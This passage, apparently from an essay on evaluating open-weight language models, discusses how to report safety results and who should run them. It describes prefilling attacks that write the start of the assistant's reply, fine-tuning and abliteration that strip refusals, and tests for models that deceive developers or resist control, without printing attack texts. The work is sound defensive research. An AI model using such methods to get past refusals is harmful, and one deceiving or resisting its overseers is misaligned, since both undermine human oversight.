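The developer could still offer a hosted version. The prefill results show that it must then stop customers from writing the start of replies, and that it shouldn't license the model to hosts that allow this. The fine-tuning result doesn't settle either point, because customers of these services can't fine-tune the model.

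The answer might change if the reviewers compared the model with what people can already download. Suppose the strongest existing open-weight model gave useful answers to 63% of the requests after the same fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' reasoning would then favour publication, because the new model would add only two percentage points. The agreed limit would still rule out publication. Either standard is defensible, but the developer must choose one before it sees the results so that it can't pick whichever one allows release.

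Data filtering could produce the opposite result. If strong prefills still got answers to 95% of the requests but only 4% of those answers were useful, the useful-answer rate would be 3.8%. If that rate were still only around 10% after serious fine-tuning, the developer could make a good case for publishing, at least for biology.

If the table covered scam messages instead, the share of useful answers would be close to 100% in every row, because almost any fluent answer is usable. The attack success rate would then be a good measure of how much the model helps an attacker, and with strong prefills it would already be close to the maximum. Reviewers would have to decide how much this adds, since many uncensored models can already write such messages.

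### What a report should state

Readers can interpret a published success rate only if they know how the testers obtained it. A report on an open-weight model should state at least:

- who wrote each part of the conversation, including the system text and the start of the assistant turn;
- which broad types of prefill the testers used, and whether they looked for ones that suited this model;
- how many tries each request got, with the same number for the test without prefilling;
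- which judge decided that an answer was harmful, how often people checked its decisions, and what happened when two judges disagreed;
- whether the model had a reasoning stage, where the testers put the prefill, and whether harmful text that appeared only in the reasoning counted;
- how useful the answers were, and how much general ability the model lost under each attack;
- exactly which weights they tested, and whether the developer will publish those weights unchanged.

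Some of these details can change a result completely, as the handling of the reasoning stage did for gpt-oss and the choice of judge did for Qwen3-Next Instruct.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting access conditions separately from a model's robustness, which would help readers compare open and closed models. If testers could prefill an open model but not a closed one, the difference in attack success rates reflects access as well as training. A fair report would give both models' results under the same conditions, then add results for attacks that only the open model's users can carry out.

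The last item in the list is easy to overlook. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a safety evaluation applies to one version of a model, not to versions other people derive from it. Even a developer's own versions can differ, which may be why OpenAI's two documents on gpt-oss are inconsistent about one biology test.

A developer can prevent such doubts by publishing a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents of the tested files. Anyone who downloads the weights can repeat the calculation and confirm that their files are identical to the tested ones. If the developer also publishes a quantised version, it should run at least the main tests on that version, since many people will use it instead of the full one. If the developer changes the training late, it should repeat the tests that the change could affect.

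The hypothetical developer could report its third result in one sentence: "Testers tried ten types of prefill, once each, in the final answer and got answers to 190 of 200 biology requests, and experts judged 40% of those answers useful." A sentence such as "the model refuses 98% of harmful requests" describes the same model but omits nearly everything someone needs to know to decide whether to publish the weights.

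### Who should run the tests

The developer has to do some of the testing itself because, before release, it is usually the only organisation with the weights, the training software and enough computing power to fine-tune a large model well. But it also wants to release the model, and it can choose weak attacks without anyone noticing. Outsiders should therefore choose at least some of the tests and be free to report what they find.

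*Apertus 1.5* describes a practical way to divide the work. The developers ran their own tests and gave three outside groups early access. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested the model's hacking ability. The Swiss defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed its overall risk. Spiez Laboratory, a government centre that specialises in nuclear, biological and chemical threats, tested its knowledge of weapons of those kinds. Government specialists are especially useful for testing weapons knowledge because they can tell whether an answer would work and are used to handling sensitive material.

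Thinking Machines also assigned testers to subjects that suited their expertise. FAR.AI tested Inkling for help with weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive its developers or resist control. An outside team with prefilling experience could add a test of the assistant turn in a few days, since the test requires no training.

For the riskiest models, Tse and colleagues want auditors to have the weights and internal activations, because testers can't abliterate or fully fine-tune a model they can reach only through an API. A developer worried about leaks can provide this access on its own premises. Reviewers should also be able to publish their main conclusions even if the developer disagrees. METR lacked that freedom in the gpt-oss review because it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

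Casper and colleagues also note that some major developers of open-weight models do not consistently promise legal protection for good-faith safety research on released models, and that some impose terms or technical obstacles that hinder it. A developer that cites outside scrutiny as a benefit of openness should at least allow this research.

Independent testing is also useful only if somebody acts on the results. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They want AI safety institutes and subject experts to define common thresholds, and governments to turn these into policy. Without common thresholds, a developer can still publish a model after a thorough review returns a bad result.

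### Publishing results without a recipe

Outsiders can't check a safety claim without details, but some of those details would help attackers. A prefilling attack is just text, so anyone could copy a prefill like the one FAR.AI used on K3.1 Pro.

Software companies usually disclose flaws privately and publish them once a fix is ready. This works less well for open weights because, as Tse and colleagues note, a corrected version protects only people who choose to install it, and an attacker can keep the old one. Private disclosure is therefore most useful before release, when the developer can still retrain the model or offer it only as a hosted service.

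After release, testers have little reason to publish the wording of the prefills. Hosts can block prefilling as a feature without knowing which texts work. Users and regulators mainly want to know how often refusals fail and under what conditions. A public report can give that information by describing the types of prefill in general terms and including the experts' marks without the harmful answers.

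The exact texts, requests and answers can go to a small group of qualified testers who agree to keep them private. They can repeat the experiment and publicly confirm or dispute the rates. This is less open than ordinary science, but it is better than asking readers to trust a single team. The testers can still publish their judge's instructions, how they counted successes and the number of failures, none of which would help an attacker much.

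Developers should get the same information, ideally before journalists do. Alice, the AI security company that worked with the Financial Times on its abliteration tests, did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub before sharing its findings with the newspaper. Early notice would probably have changed little in that case, since Heretic was already public. But it could give a developer time to change its decision if a newly found prefill works on a model still awaiting release.
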